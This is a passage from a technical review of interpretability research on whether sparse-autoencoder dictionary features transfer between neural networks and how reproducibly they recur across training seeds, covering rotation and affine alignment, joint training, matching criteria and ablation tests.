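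The warning is sound, but the numbers conflict with the rest of the paper. A rotation changes a dictionary's decoder directions as well as its encoder rows, and after a random rotation, a direction has almost no similarity to the original. Among 4,096 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions, the best match for a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.16. Separately trained dictionaries in randomly rotated coordinates should therefore score about 0.16 rather than 0.91.

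One possible explanation is that all the dictionaries started from the same random values and training moved most of their features very little. If two copies of a direction each turn by an angle $\varphi$ in unrelated ways, the cosine between them falls to about $\cos^2\varphi$. An average cosine of 0.92 corresponds to a turn of only about 16 degrees.

Features that never fire would not change direction, because a coefficient that is always zero gives no gradient to the encoder row or the decoder direction. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) measured how far features had moved from their starting directions in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They left dead features out of the plot to keep the region around a cosine of 1 readable, which suggests that those features had hardly moved.

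The small amount of training is consistent with this explanation. McCann used 65,536 Pythia activations, only 16 per feature, while Chen and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for a dictionary on a Pythia model of similar size. McCann's reproduction instructions allow about three hours to train the Pythia dictionaries on a consumer graphics card, or about three minutes each if that covers one dictionary for each of nine models at seven points.

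McCann's paper does not specify the dictionaries' starting values, so the explanation is a conjecture. The public code should show whether the starting values were the same, and a rerun with a different dictionary seed for each model would test the explanation. If it is right, the 99 percent match reflects the shared starting point and is not evidence about the networks.

If the dictionary directions stayed close to their random starting values, the transfer experiment did not test features that anyone would want to interpret. 4,096 such directions can still reconstruct 512-dimensional activations well if enough are active at once, and McCann doesn't report how many were. The firing correlations might also understate transfer, since features that never fire would lower the average if they counted as zero. Repeating the experiment with well-trained, strictly sparse dictionaries would reduce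 the risk of both overstating and understating transfer.

### Steering vectors

McCann states in the abstract that the rotation transfers steering vectors as well as dictionaries, but used only unrotated steering vectors in the experiments. Each vector was the average activation on one class of inputs minus the average on another, and McCann added it unchanged to the other networks.

In the small networks with shared input and output weights, some vectors transferred better than others. A vector that shifted the count of open brackets worked almost equally well in the other networks, because the shared output weights fix the direction that represents the count. A vector that suppressed the signal for a broken rule needed about four times the dose in the other networks. A third vector, meant to strengthen the signal for closing brackets, had no effect on its own network at a low dose but cut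 accuracy in the others by 18 percentage points.

In Pythia-70m, McCann built vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers from 20 sentences per class. All three disturbed the other models between 1.8 and 10 times as much as they disturbed Pythia-70m. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer and writes that such vectors act with the opposite sign. The measurements can't show a change of sign because they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and measures the size of the change in a model's predictions but not its direction. The rotation account doesn't predict a reversal either, because a random rotation makes a vector perpendicular to its counterpart rather than opposite.

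A simpler explanation is that the unrotated vector points in an arbitrary direction in the new model, and adding a vector like that disrupts the model. Adding random vectors of the same length would test this. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann predicts better steering after rotation but does not report it as a result.

### Affine maps between models of different sizes

Chen and colleagues did test transformed steering vectors, but between models of different sizes from the same family. They paired Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The residual streams in each pair have different widths, so no rotation can map one to the other. Instead, they trained two affine maps, each a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift. One maps the smaller model's activations to the larger model's, and the other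 does the reverse. The training loss penalises errors in both directions, as well as any change in an activation that is mapped to the other model and back.

To use the smaller model's dictionary on the larger one, they map the larger model's activation down, apply the dictionary, and map the reconstruction back up:

$$h_B \;\longrightarrow\; h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow \;\longrightarrow\; \text{dictionary} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{h}_A P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow .$$

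Because both maps are affine, the three steps can be combined into a single converted dictionary. The table shows how well this dictionary works without further training. The rise in loss measures how much worse the model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

| | Pythia, 70 to 160 million | GPT-2, small to medium | Gemma 2, 2 to 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EV on the smaller model | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
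| EV on the larger model | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Rise in loss, smaller model | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Rise in loss, larger model | 2.16 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

Chen and colleagues point out that the converted dictionary can describe only as many dimensions as the smaller model has, 512 of the larger model's 768 for the Pythia pair. Their other measurements suggest that this is not the main problem. Mapping the larger model's activations down and back up, with no dictionary in between, raises its loss by only 0.15 for Pythia and 0.04 for GPT-2, so the narrower space preserves most of the information the larger model uses. But the training penalty rewards preserving that information anywhere in the smaller model's space, including in directions the smaller model seldom uses. Training a dictionary on the smaller model does little to make it represent those directions.

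These scores are much lower than McCann's, even though the maps come from a more flexible family. The difference in model size probably explains part of the gap. The dictionaries also differ, since the Pythia one allows only 16 active features at a time. McCann argues that the best map between two seeds is orthogonal, not merely affine, but Procrustes fits only orthogonal matrices, so the experiment can't rule out that a non-orthogonal affine map does better.

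Other tests by Chen and colleagues gave better results. They ran the first half of GPT-2 small, mapped its activations into GPT-2 medium's space, and ran the second half of GPT-2 medium on them. The combination had a loss of 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 small's 3.07 but well above GPT-2 medium's 2.77. The converted dictionaries were also good starting points for training. For the Pythia pair, training from a converted dictionary took 30 to 50 percent less computation to reach an EV of around 0.9, including the computation used to fit the maps.

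For steering, they computed a vector for each of 20 languages in each Gemma model, mapped it to the other model, and measured how often that model then answered English prompts in that language. The German vectors worked nearly as well after the transfer. In the smaller model, its own vector produced German in 81 percent of answers, and the larger model's vector did so in 79 percent. The figures were 72 and 6 percent for Hungarian, and 50 and 0 percent for Latvian. Transfer tended to work better for languages that are more common in the web text used to fit the maps. The maps are fitted to minimise average error, and errors on rare languages add little to that average, just as a rare feature that has stopped working barely changes EV.

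Individual features also varied in how well they transferred. Chen and colleagues multiplied each feature's activity by its direct contribution to the score of the actual next token, then correlated this product between the original and converted dictionaries. Features that respond to sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, mostly transferred well. Features tied to particular content tended to transfer either very well or badly. One GPT-2 feature that suppresses an attention head still did so after the transfer, but in the larger model it also increased another head's activity.

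### Networks with a shared training history

Dictionaries sometimes transfer between networks without alignment. *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) applied dictionaries trained on base language models to the chat versions of the same models, and vice versa. Reconstruction stayed good for Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model. It failed for the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, but briefly fine-tuning the dictionary restored it.

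A chat model inherits its base model's neuron order and residual coordinates, so a dictionary trained on one fails on the other only if fine-tuning has changed them. Successful transfer between base and chat models is therefore weak evidence that dictionaries transfer between networks trained from different seeds.

Within one training run, the coordinates can drift too far for a dictionary to work on another checkpoint without a rotation. McCann trained a dictionary at one layer of a Pythia-70m model and compared the model's checkpoints at steps 3,000 and 143,000. EV was −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one, compared with 0.91 for the dictionary on its own checkpoint. The distance between the fitted rotation and the identity was 16.8, so a typical direction had a cosine of about 0.72 with its earlier position.

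The rotated reconstruction was worse here than between any two fully trained models, although the coordinates had moved much less. Presumably the earlier checkpoint had not yet learned some of what the fully trained model represents, and a rotation cannot add what is missing. McCann regards this as the least certain result because it comes from one pair of checkpoints at one layer.

### Training one dictionary on several networks

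*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, September 2026) replaced alignment with joint training. It trained a single dictionary of 32,768 features on four language models from different developers (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3), each with one to two billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a feature with a given number is supposed to mean the same thing in all four.

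Two parts of the training enforce this. All models have to use the same 128 features for a given piece of text. In half of the training steps their combined scores determine the selection, and in the other half a randomly chosen model makes it alone. The loss also rewards each model's coefficients for reconstructing the other models' activations. With $N$ models, and apart from a term that revives unused features, it is

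$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m \frac{\|x_m - \hat{x}_m\|^2}{\|x_m\|^2} + \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m \neq m'} \frac{\|x_{m'} - \hat{x}_{m \to m'}\|^2}{\|x_{m'}\|^2},$$

where $\hat{x}_{m\to m'}$ is the reconstruction of model $m'$ from model $m$'s coefficients.

The shared dictionary reached an average explained variance of 0.803, compared with 0.831 for separate dictionaries. When features were selected separately for each model on new text, the median correlation between a feature's activity in two models was 0.785. This correlation reflects the models themselves, because no encoder could produce it on new text if their activations didn't contain common information.

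But this experiment can't show that separately trained dictionaries agree, because its training rewards agreement. In an earlier version, Ognev and colleagues trained without the reward for reconstructing other models. Each model's reconstruction of itself barely changed, falling from 94.5 to 94.3 percent of the level reached by a separate dictionary. The correlation between models fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the explained variance when reconstructing one model from another's coefficients fell from 0.60 to 0.04. A dictionary can therefore describe each model equally well whether or not its features correspond across models, and training on one model at a time does nothing to favour features that correspond.

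In the earlier example of coloured shapes, separate training might produce the six-feature dictionary for one network and the nine-feature dictionary for another. Joint training would produce one of these dictionaries for both networks, which would hide the difference.

Joint training may still save a lot of work. Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder for Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another developer. The frozen dictionary's EV matched that of a dictionary trained for Hunyuan alone. The researchers also found that written descriptions of features often carried over to the other models, though only 17 percent of the features had a description clear enough to test. The features' effects agreed less well than their meanings, with a correlation of about 0.5 between models. Nobody has yet attached different seeds of one model to a shared dictionary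 in this way.

### Comparing separately trained dictionaries

The older approach is to train a dictionary on each network and look for corresponding features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers from different seeds, trained a dictionary on each one's feed-forward neuron activations, and paired the features by the correlation of their activity. The two dictionaries' features were mostly similar, and resembled each other more than they resembled their own network's neurons. Comparing activity requires no alignment, but it doesn't show whether one network's dictionary would work on the other.

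Lan and colleagues paired features in the same way across larger models, including Pythia, Gemma and Llama models of different sizes or versions. They used two scores that rotation doesn't change, although McCann describes both studies as relying on decoder cosines. For the first score, they listed the distances between all pairs of features in each dictionary and correlated the two lists. For the second, SVCCA, they reduced each set of decoder directions to its main dimensions and found the combinations of those dimensions that correlate best across the paired features.

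Both scores were high between middle layers, and significantly higher than for random pairings. This shows that the pairing captures something about the geometry, but not that a rotation relates the two dictionaries, because SVCCA can also be high when the map between them stretches some directions and shrinks others. Lan and colleagues also compared models that differ in more than their seeds, and they scored only pairs that shared at least one keyword among their top five tokens, after removing those whose most activating tokens were mainly punctuation or spaces.

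Ognev and colleagues provide a baseline for these comparisons. For each feature in their four models' separate dictionaries, they found the most correlated feature in another model's dictionary. The median correlation was about 0.45, no lower than McCann's average for a single dictionary on two Pythia seeds, even though the four models come from different developers. But this comparison favors the separate dictionaries, because each feature was matched with the best of 32,768 candidates, while McCann compared each feature only with itself.

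The same comparison between two dictionaries trained on Qwen3 from different dictionary seeds gave a median correlation of 0.77. Both dictionaries were trained on the same network, so the whole shortfall from a perfect match came from the dictionaries. Two networks trained from different seeds would presumably score between 0.45 and 0.77 on this measure, but a score of 0.7 would not justify concluding that their features differ.

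## How far dictionaries disagree on a single network

A researcher has to know how well two dictionaries of the same network match before attributing a mismatch between two networks' dictionaries to the networks themselves. In published results, the share of features that match ranges from about 1 percent to more than 90 percent, depending on the size of the dictionaries, how long they trained and what counts as a match.

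### Counting shared features

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK dictionaries with 32,768 features on the output of one feed-forward block of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens and changing only the starting values between runs. Their strict rule counts a feature as shared only if separate Hungarian matchings of encoder rows and decoder directions agree on its counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this rule, two dictionaries shared 42 percent of their features. Dictionaries with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent.

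The paired features were either close counterparts or nearly unrelated. Features without a close counterpart can still have a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted with 86.5 percent accuracy where the feature was active. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to short strings inside longer words.

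Training more dictionaries recovers the missing features only slowly. With nine dictionaries, about 35 percent of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 percent chance of matching in each other dictionary, only about 1 percent would have remained unmatched. Some features therefore reappear much more reliably than others.

Agreement falls as dictionaries grow. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports matches for 91.8 percent of features between dictionaries with 512 features, 87.0 percent with 4,096 and 54.5 percent with 32,768, although the largest dictionaries also had twice as many features active at a time. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average of 93.3 percent over five seeds for a dictionary with 15 features. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement rose with longer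 training and fell when the TopK rule allowed more active features.

They found that ReLU dictionaries agreed more than TopK dictionaries, even at the same sparsity, and suggest that the sudden jumps of the TopK rule may be part of the reason. However, Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that Song and colleagues found TopK dictionaries more consistent than standard ones. Different numbers of dead features, which never fire, may explain part of the conflict.

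### Features that reappear and features that do not

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how likely each feature is to reappear. They took one of their 96 GPT-2 dictionaries as a reference and searched the other 95 for a feature with a similar decoder direction. For feature $i$ with direction $d_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{ \max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7 \Big\},$$

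where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if dictionary $k$ contains a match and 0 otherwise. They call a feature stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Many features reappeared in nearly every dictionary, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

The table compares types of dictionary with 16,384 features each. JumpReLU dictionaries learn a separate threshold for each feature.

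| Dictionary | Features active at a time | EV | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The ReLU dictionary is the most reproducible but reconstructs activations least accurately. Longer training doesn't remove the unstable features from TopK dictionaries. The share of unstable features fell early in training, then levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

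Unstable features seem to contribute less to the model's output. They fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, choosing both at random. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions. Automatic descriptions of unstable features often mention spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while those of stable features more often mention phrases and constructions, such as "so as to".

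Two dictionaries that share half their features may therefore agree on much more than half of what they contribute. But the most important features can be shared less often than the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, in five models whose activations vary mostly along a few directions, two dictionaries shared on average only 5 to 11 percent of the 50 most important features, compared with 47 to 63 percent of all features. The paper attributes this to massive activations, which are values far larger than the rest. Features moderately aligned with the main direction of variation almost never recurred, while the few closely aligned with it always did.

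Both findings can be true if the important exceptions are few. The GPT-2 dictionaries have about 1,600 unstable features, so random samples would often miss most of a group of 50. A sharing rate of 5 to 11 percent would also put many of the 50 just outside the definition of unstable. Researchers comparing networks therefore can't assume that the matched features include the most important ones.

### The same subspace, different features

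To explain why some features don't reappear, Gerasimov and colleagues looked at the subspace these unstable features span. Its effective rank, a smoothed count of the dimensions a set of vectors uses, was 59 to 65 percent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for stable features. The main directions of one dictionary's unstable features also accurately described another dictionary's unstable features.

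This subspace is still large, at roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, and a random 480-dimensional subspace would capture about 62 percent of a typical vector's squared length. In a second, more specific test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier on one dictionary to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions, and it worked about equally well on another. Unstable features therefore tend to occupy the same region of activation space in both dictionaries.

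Synthetic data from Gerasimov and colleagues show how different dictionaries can find the same region without finding the same features in it. They used 80 unrelated directions in a 32-dimensional space and 20 confined to a plane, and made each activation by adding 8 directions chosen at random. When several of the plane's directions are active, they add up to one vector in the plane, which has only two coordinates. For example, two directions of length 1 at 30 and 60 degrees add up to a vector at 45 degrees, which a dictionary can reconstruct with one feature at 45 degrees instead of the two original ones.

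A few such features can approximate every sum in the plane, but a few can't do the same for the other 80 directions, which form 3,160 pairs, each with its own sum. Training therefore strongly favors learning the 80 individually, but it can divide up the plane in many ways, and the starting values influence which one it finds. In the experiment, features for the 80 unrelated directions reappeared almost every time, while those for the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time.

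If the usual cosine cutoff of 0.7 applied here, a different choice of directions within the plane can't fully explain the disagreement. That cutoff allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so each feature matches about a quarter of all directions in the plane. If the second dictionary had 20 features at random angles in the plane, a given feature would have no match only 0.3 percent of the time. Either the dictionaries learned few features in the plane, or many of the learned features point partly out of it. The explanation works better for larger subspaces, because random directions are less likely to match. In ten dimensions, a random direction comes this close to a given one less than 1 percent of the time.

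Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how close each feature in Pythia-70M was to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Crowded features reappeared more often, and crowding predicted stability better than any of the other five measures. They had expected crowded features to be less stable, because there is more freedom to rotate them. The result also differs from the synthetic data, where the 20 crowded directions were the ones that failed to reappear.

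Lim and colleagues also checked whether crowded features match only because some feature is always nearby. Stable features and their closest counterparts fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-closest candidate was at most 0.03. These correlations show that the matches are real. Lim and colleagues also present them as evidence against the subspace explanation, but Gerasimov and colleagues proposed that explanation for features that have no match.

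### How the definition of a match changes the result

Even at a fixed cosine cutoff, the percentage of features shared among the GPT-2 dictionaries varies widely with the definition of "shared." On average, a feature reappears in about 75 percent of the other dictionaries, so two dictionaries would typically share about 75 percent of their features. Only 52 percent of features reappear in at least 95 percent of the dictionaries, but 90 percent reappear in more than 5 percent of them.

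The percentage also depends on whether dead features, which never fire, are counted. Lim and colleagues called a feature stable if it had a match in both of two other dictionaries. They found that 64 percent of features were stable with 64 active at a time, and 56 percent with 128 active. With 256 active, the share was 3.4 percent, but 69 percent of the features in that dictionary were dead. Among those that fired regularly, about 16 percent were stable.

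Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, report some of the lowest figures for agreement between dictionaries. They studied language models with one to two billion parameters, before and after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. They counted two features as a match only if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Between dictionaries trained on the same model, 1.1 to 3.9 percent of features matched.

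Their stricter definition probably explains little of the gap, since Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, found that the pairing method hardly matters. The amount of training data probably matters more, because Borobia and colleagues used only 1.5 million tokens. Lim and colleagues found that 15 percent of the features they could classify were stable after training on 50 million tokens, and 76 percent after a billion. They classified only features that fired often enough and matched in both of the other dictionaries or in neither.

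Matching features by decoder direction can also give completely different results from matching them by activity. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two features can have identical directions but never fire together, or perpendicular directions but always fire together, even when both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. For example, suppose every activation has the form $(t, t)$ with $t > 0$, and both dictionaries have features along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The first feature of one dictionary and the second feature of the other always fire together with the same coefficient, $t$, but their directions are perpendicular.

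Suvorikova and colleagues weight each feature by its energy, the average of its squared coefficient, instead of counting it as matched or unmatched. They then find the way to move the energy of one dictionary's features onto the other's that minimizes a total penalty, which is smaller for moves between features with similar activity. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, they compared two features that both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The procedure assigned 98.75 percent of the first feature's energy to the second, but this made up only 54.76 percent of the second feature's energy.

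Relative to their energy, weak features contribute more to the disagreement between dictionaries than strong ones do. In three larger models, the weakest features, which together had 10 percent of the energy, accounted for 28 to 40 percent of the total weighted cost. The strongest, which had 50 percent of the energy, accounted for only 16 to 29 percent. An unweighted count gives weak features even more influence because there are so many of them. The cost also depends on the text. In the tiny model, it was 2.6 percent higher on stories about families than on stories about animals.

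### Whether better training helps

Researchers can make dictionaries agree more by changing how they train them. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, start from the observation that ordinary training lets a feature's encoder row $e$ and decoder direction $d$ point in unrelated directions. Suppose a dictionary has one feature, no biases and only one activation $x$ to reconstruct. A perfect reconstruction requires $x = (e \cdot x)\,d$, so $x$ is a multiple of $d$. Writing $x = \alpha d$ gives $\alpha = \alpha\,(e \cdot d)$, and therefore $e \cdot d = 1$. Aligned training imposes this condition on every feature by setting

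$$e_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\, d_i,$$

where training can adjust $a_i$ freely.

On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 features, dictionaries trained this way were more similar across seeds than ordinary ones throughout training. The method also left almost no dead features. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the improvement to fewer possible solutions, but the lack of dead features may also contribute, because dead features stay near their random starting directions. They measured similarity as the average cosine between each feature and its closest match, which doesn't translate directly into a share of matched features.

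Gerasimov and colleagues instead combined features from several dictionaries. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the result as a new dictionary. This dictionary had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary TopK dictionary and almost the same EV. But the brief training made some features less reproducible, which suggests that features specific to one run can still improve the reconstruction. The method also requires several complete dictionaries.

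High agreement can also come from a shared starting point. Archetypal dictionaries, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, keep each decoder direction close to weighted averages of cluster centres in the data. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung point out that every run starts from the same cluster centres, so the decoders are identical before training begins. They tested the effects of the constraint and the starting values separately. The table shows the average cosine distance between matched features, where 0 means identical directions.

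| Dictionary | DINOv2, an image model | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The shared start alone produced more agreement than the archetypal method. In a separate experiment, Brzozowski and Chung gave the archetypal dictionaries different random starting points. After 50 million tokens, the distance between dictionaries was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK dictionaries. They recommend measuring agreement throughout training, because only runs that start far apart and then converge show that the data favours a particular solution.

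They also warn that cosines can be misleading unless researchers first subtract the mean activation. If three vectors are equally long and perpendicular to each other, adding the third to both of the others raises the cosine between those two from 0 to 0.5. In Pythia-160M, the average cosine between cluster centres was 0.36 before subtracting the mean and almost zero afterwards.

A shared start may also explain the close agreement reported in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which compared dictionaries trained with different seeds and data orders on PaliGemma 2, an image-and-text model. Features with the same index in both dictionaries had an average cosine of 0.93, and more than 99 percent were each other's best match. Features would not be expected to line up by index if the dictionaries had independent random starts, so both probably began from a common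 dictionary.

When runs with different starts agree, this shows that the data and the training method together favour a particular description, but it doesn't prove that the features are the network's own. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, always gives the same answer if no two directions have equal variance, yet few researchers would conclude from this that a network's concepts must be perpendicular. Similarly, in the earlier example of coloured shapes, every dictionary might have a feature for blue squares because the sparsity penalty favours it, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

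Testing features for stability rules out some bad descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 model with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the features could score well, but hardly any features were stable. Stability is therefore evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned in training, which a plausible description alone is not.

Dictionaries that agree more closely on a single network are useful for comparing networks because they make smaller differences between networks visible. This is true whether or not their features are ones the network actually uses, but only if the agreement doesn't come from shared starting values. Shared starting values can make different networks look alike, and if the networks' coordinates differ by a rotation, they can create a mismatch that the networks don't have.

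### Comparing two networks against the baseline

A fair comparison requires several dictionaries for each network. Suppose a researcher trains three on network A and three on network B, which is aligned to A, all with different seeds but the same method, size and data. This gives three comparisons within each network and nine between them. The numbers below are invented.

| Comparison | Average share of features matched |
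|---|---|
| Two dictionaries of A | 62% |
| Two dictionaries of the twin | 58% |
| One dictionary of each | 45% |

On average, 60 percent of features match between dictionaries trained on the same network. The researcher would therefore expect 40 percent to fail to match even if the two networks were identical. Between the networks, 55 percent fail to match, which leaves 15 percentage points that need another explanation. As a rough estimate, three quarters (45/60) of the features that a dictionary can reproduce also appear in the other network.

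The 45 percent match rate alone would not have shown any difference between the networks. Two identical networks could easily have 131,000-feature dictionaries that match at only 30 percent, the rate Paulo and Belrose found between dictionaries trained on Llama 3 8B.

The missing 15 points don't prove that the networks have different features either, because the alignment may be imperfect. If the alignment leaves corresponding directions rotated by an angle $\varphi$, in a way unrelated to their existing difference, a cosine of $c$ falls to about $c \cos\varphi$. A rotation of just over 21 degrees would take a pair with a cosine of 0.75 below 0.7. Reporting all the cosines, not just the share above the cutoff, would show whether many pairs fell only slightly short.

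The optimiser can also contribute, because Adam's updates depend on the choice of coordinates. To test this, one could train dictionaries on a randomly rotated copy of A's activations and then rotate them back. If they also matched A's other dictionaries at only 45 percent, a match that low would not show that the networks differ. The order of the training data may matter too. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept it fixed, and Lim and colleagues think this makes dictionaries easier to match. If they are right, a baseline measured with a fixed order would be too high for a comparison in which the order varies.

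The researcher could make the test more sensitive by using only features that are stable within A. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5,000 of A's features each have at least a 95 percent chance of reappearing in a new dictionary of A. That dictionary should then miss at most about 250 of them. If a dictionary of the twin misses 2,000, variation between dictionary seeds can't explain the loss, so either the networks differ or the alignment is wrong. The researcher would need many more than three dictionaries to identify the stable features, and a separate set of dictionaries to check them, because some features will seem stable by chance.

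Adding dictionaries can also reduce uncertainty more than adding test data. In the tiny story model, Suvorikova and colleagues found that with five dictionaries, the choice of seeds caused about twice as much uncertainty as the choice of documents. The nine comparisons between A and its twin also reuse the same six dictionaries, so they are not independent. They cover only one pair of networks, and a claim about model seeds in general requires several pairs.

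A baseline can also show that a match rate is too high. Borobia and colleagues compared dictionaries of original models with dictionaries of their lightly pruned versions, and typically found matches for 50 to 80 percent of features. Dictionaries trained on one model with different seeds matched on an average of only 2.8 percent. They took this gap as evidence that they were measuring real effects of pruning. But a pruned model's dictionary can hardly match the original's better than a second dictionary of the original would. They used seed 0 as the reference for the pruning comparisons, so both dictionaries probably began from the same starting values, which would raise the match rate.

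Other results in the same study fit this explanation. Heavy pruning nearly broke Llama 3.2 1B, raising its perplexity from 17.7 to 2,583, yet 51 percent of its features still had a match in the original. The match rate was 77 percent for the rarest fifth of features and 1.5 percent for the most frequent fifth. Features that rarely fire receive few updates, so they would stay closest to a shared starting point. Training the pruned models' dictionaries from new seeds would show how much of the match remains.

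## Whether matched features have the same effects

Match rates mostly compare feature directions. A researcher who removes a feature to change a network's behaviour, or traces an answer through a chain of features, also needs to know what each feature does. Li's *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests whether matched features have the same effect within each of two vision networks. Another study by Li tests whether whole attribution graphs agree in Pythia-70M. Both studies keep the network fixed and change only the dictionary seed, so neither tests transfer between networks. They show how well effects agree within the same network, a level of agreement that aligned networks would have to match.

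### Removing a feature and removing its match

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* used three combinations of encoder, layer and dictionary size. The encoders were DINOv2 and SigLIP, vision models that turn an image into one vector per patch and refine these vectors layer by layer. For each combination, the study trained five ReLU dictionaries from different seeds and sampled 128 features from each. Hungarian matching on decoder directions then paired each sampled feature with one feature in each of the other four dictionaries, giving 2,560 pairs per combination.

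To remove a feature, the study subtracted its coefficient times its decoder direction from every vector at one layer, then ran the remaining layers. Let $\delta$ be the resulting change in the encoder's output, and $\delta'$ the change from removing the partner instead. The output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2},$$

summed over 500 images on which no dictionary had trained. A pair passes the output test if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half as long as the first change. A partner whose removal has the right effect at half the strength just passes. One whose removal has no effect at all has an error of 1. If the two effects are equally large, they pass when the angle between them is less than about 29 degrees.

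| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in each dictionary | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Features active at a time | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | 20% | 52% | 79% |
| Pairs that pass the output test | 12% | 41% | 70% |
| Features that pass with all four partners | 8% | 33% | 58% |

Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but so did many pairs that failed. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 41 percent of the pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed. Paulo and Belrose use almost the same rule to count shared features, so their counts may include features with different effects.

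Bounds other than 0.25 give the same ranking of the three settings. With a bound of 0.1, the pass rate is 7.5 percent in the first setting and 61 percent in the third. With a bound of 0.5, the rates are 16 and 75 percent.

Control pairs almost never passed. In one control, the second dictionary kept its random starting directions and learned only its encoder and biases. These dictionaries still explained 82 to 89 percent of the variance, but none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct activations well without their features having matching effects. Another control kept the trained dictionaries but exchanged partners at random, and none of 4,608 pairs passed. A third control, run in two of the settings, used dictionaries trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations. Only one of 5,120 pairs passed, so the matches depend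 on more than the activations' covariance.

The effects of some features reproduce much more reliably than those of others. In the third setting, 58 percent of features passed with all four partners, compared with the 24 percent expected if each pair had an independent 70 percent chance of passing.

The three settings differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell why the pass rates vary so much. The dictionaries with the most active features had the fewest good matches, which may be part of the reason. All the rates might also rise with more training data. Each dictionary was trained on only 4,000 images, or about a million vectors, with each vector used roughly 80 to 100 times. Lim and colleagues found that dictionaries of a language model agreed much more after training on more text.

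### How a high decoder cosine can mislead

The output test has to run the rest of the network for every removal. The study also made a cheaper comparison at the layer where it removed the features. There, removing a feature with coefficient $z$ and direction $d$ subtracts $z\,d$, and removing its partner subtracts $z'd'$. Both directions have length 1, so the layer error is

$$\frac{\sum \|z'd' - z\,d\|^2}{\sum z^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho .$$

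The 1 is the squared size of the first feature's contribution to the layer, which serves as the unit for the other terms. The ratio $r$ is the overall strength of the partner's coefficients divided by that of the first feature's, so $r^2$ is the squared size of the partner's contribution in that unit. The last term subtracts the overlap between the two contributions. It contains the decoder cosine $c$ and the code cosine $\rho$, which is the cosine between the two features' lists of coefficients over all image positions. The code cosine is 1 if the coefficients are always in the same proportion and 0 if the features never fire together.

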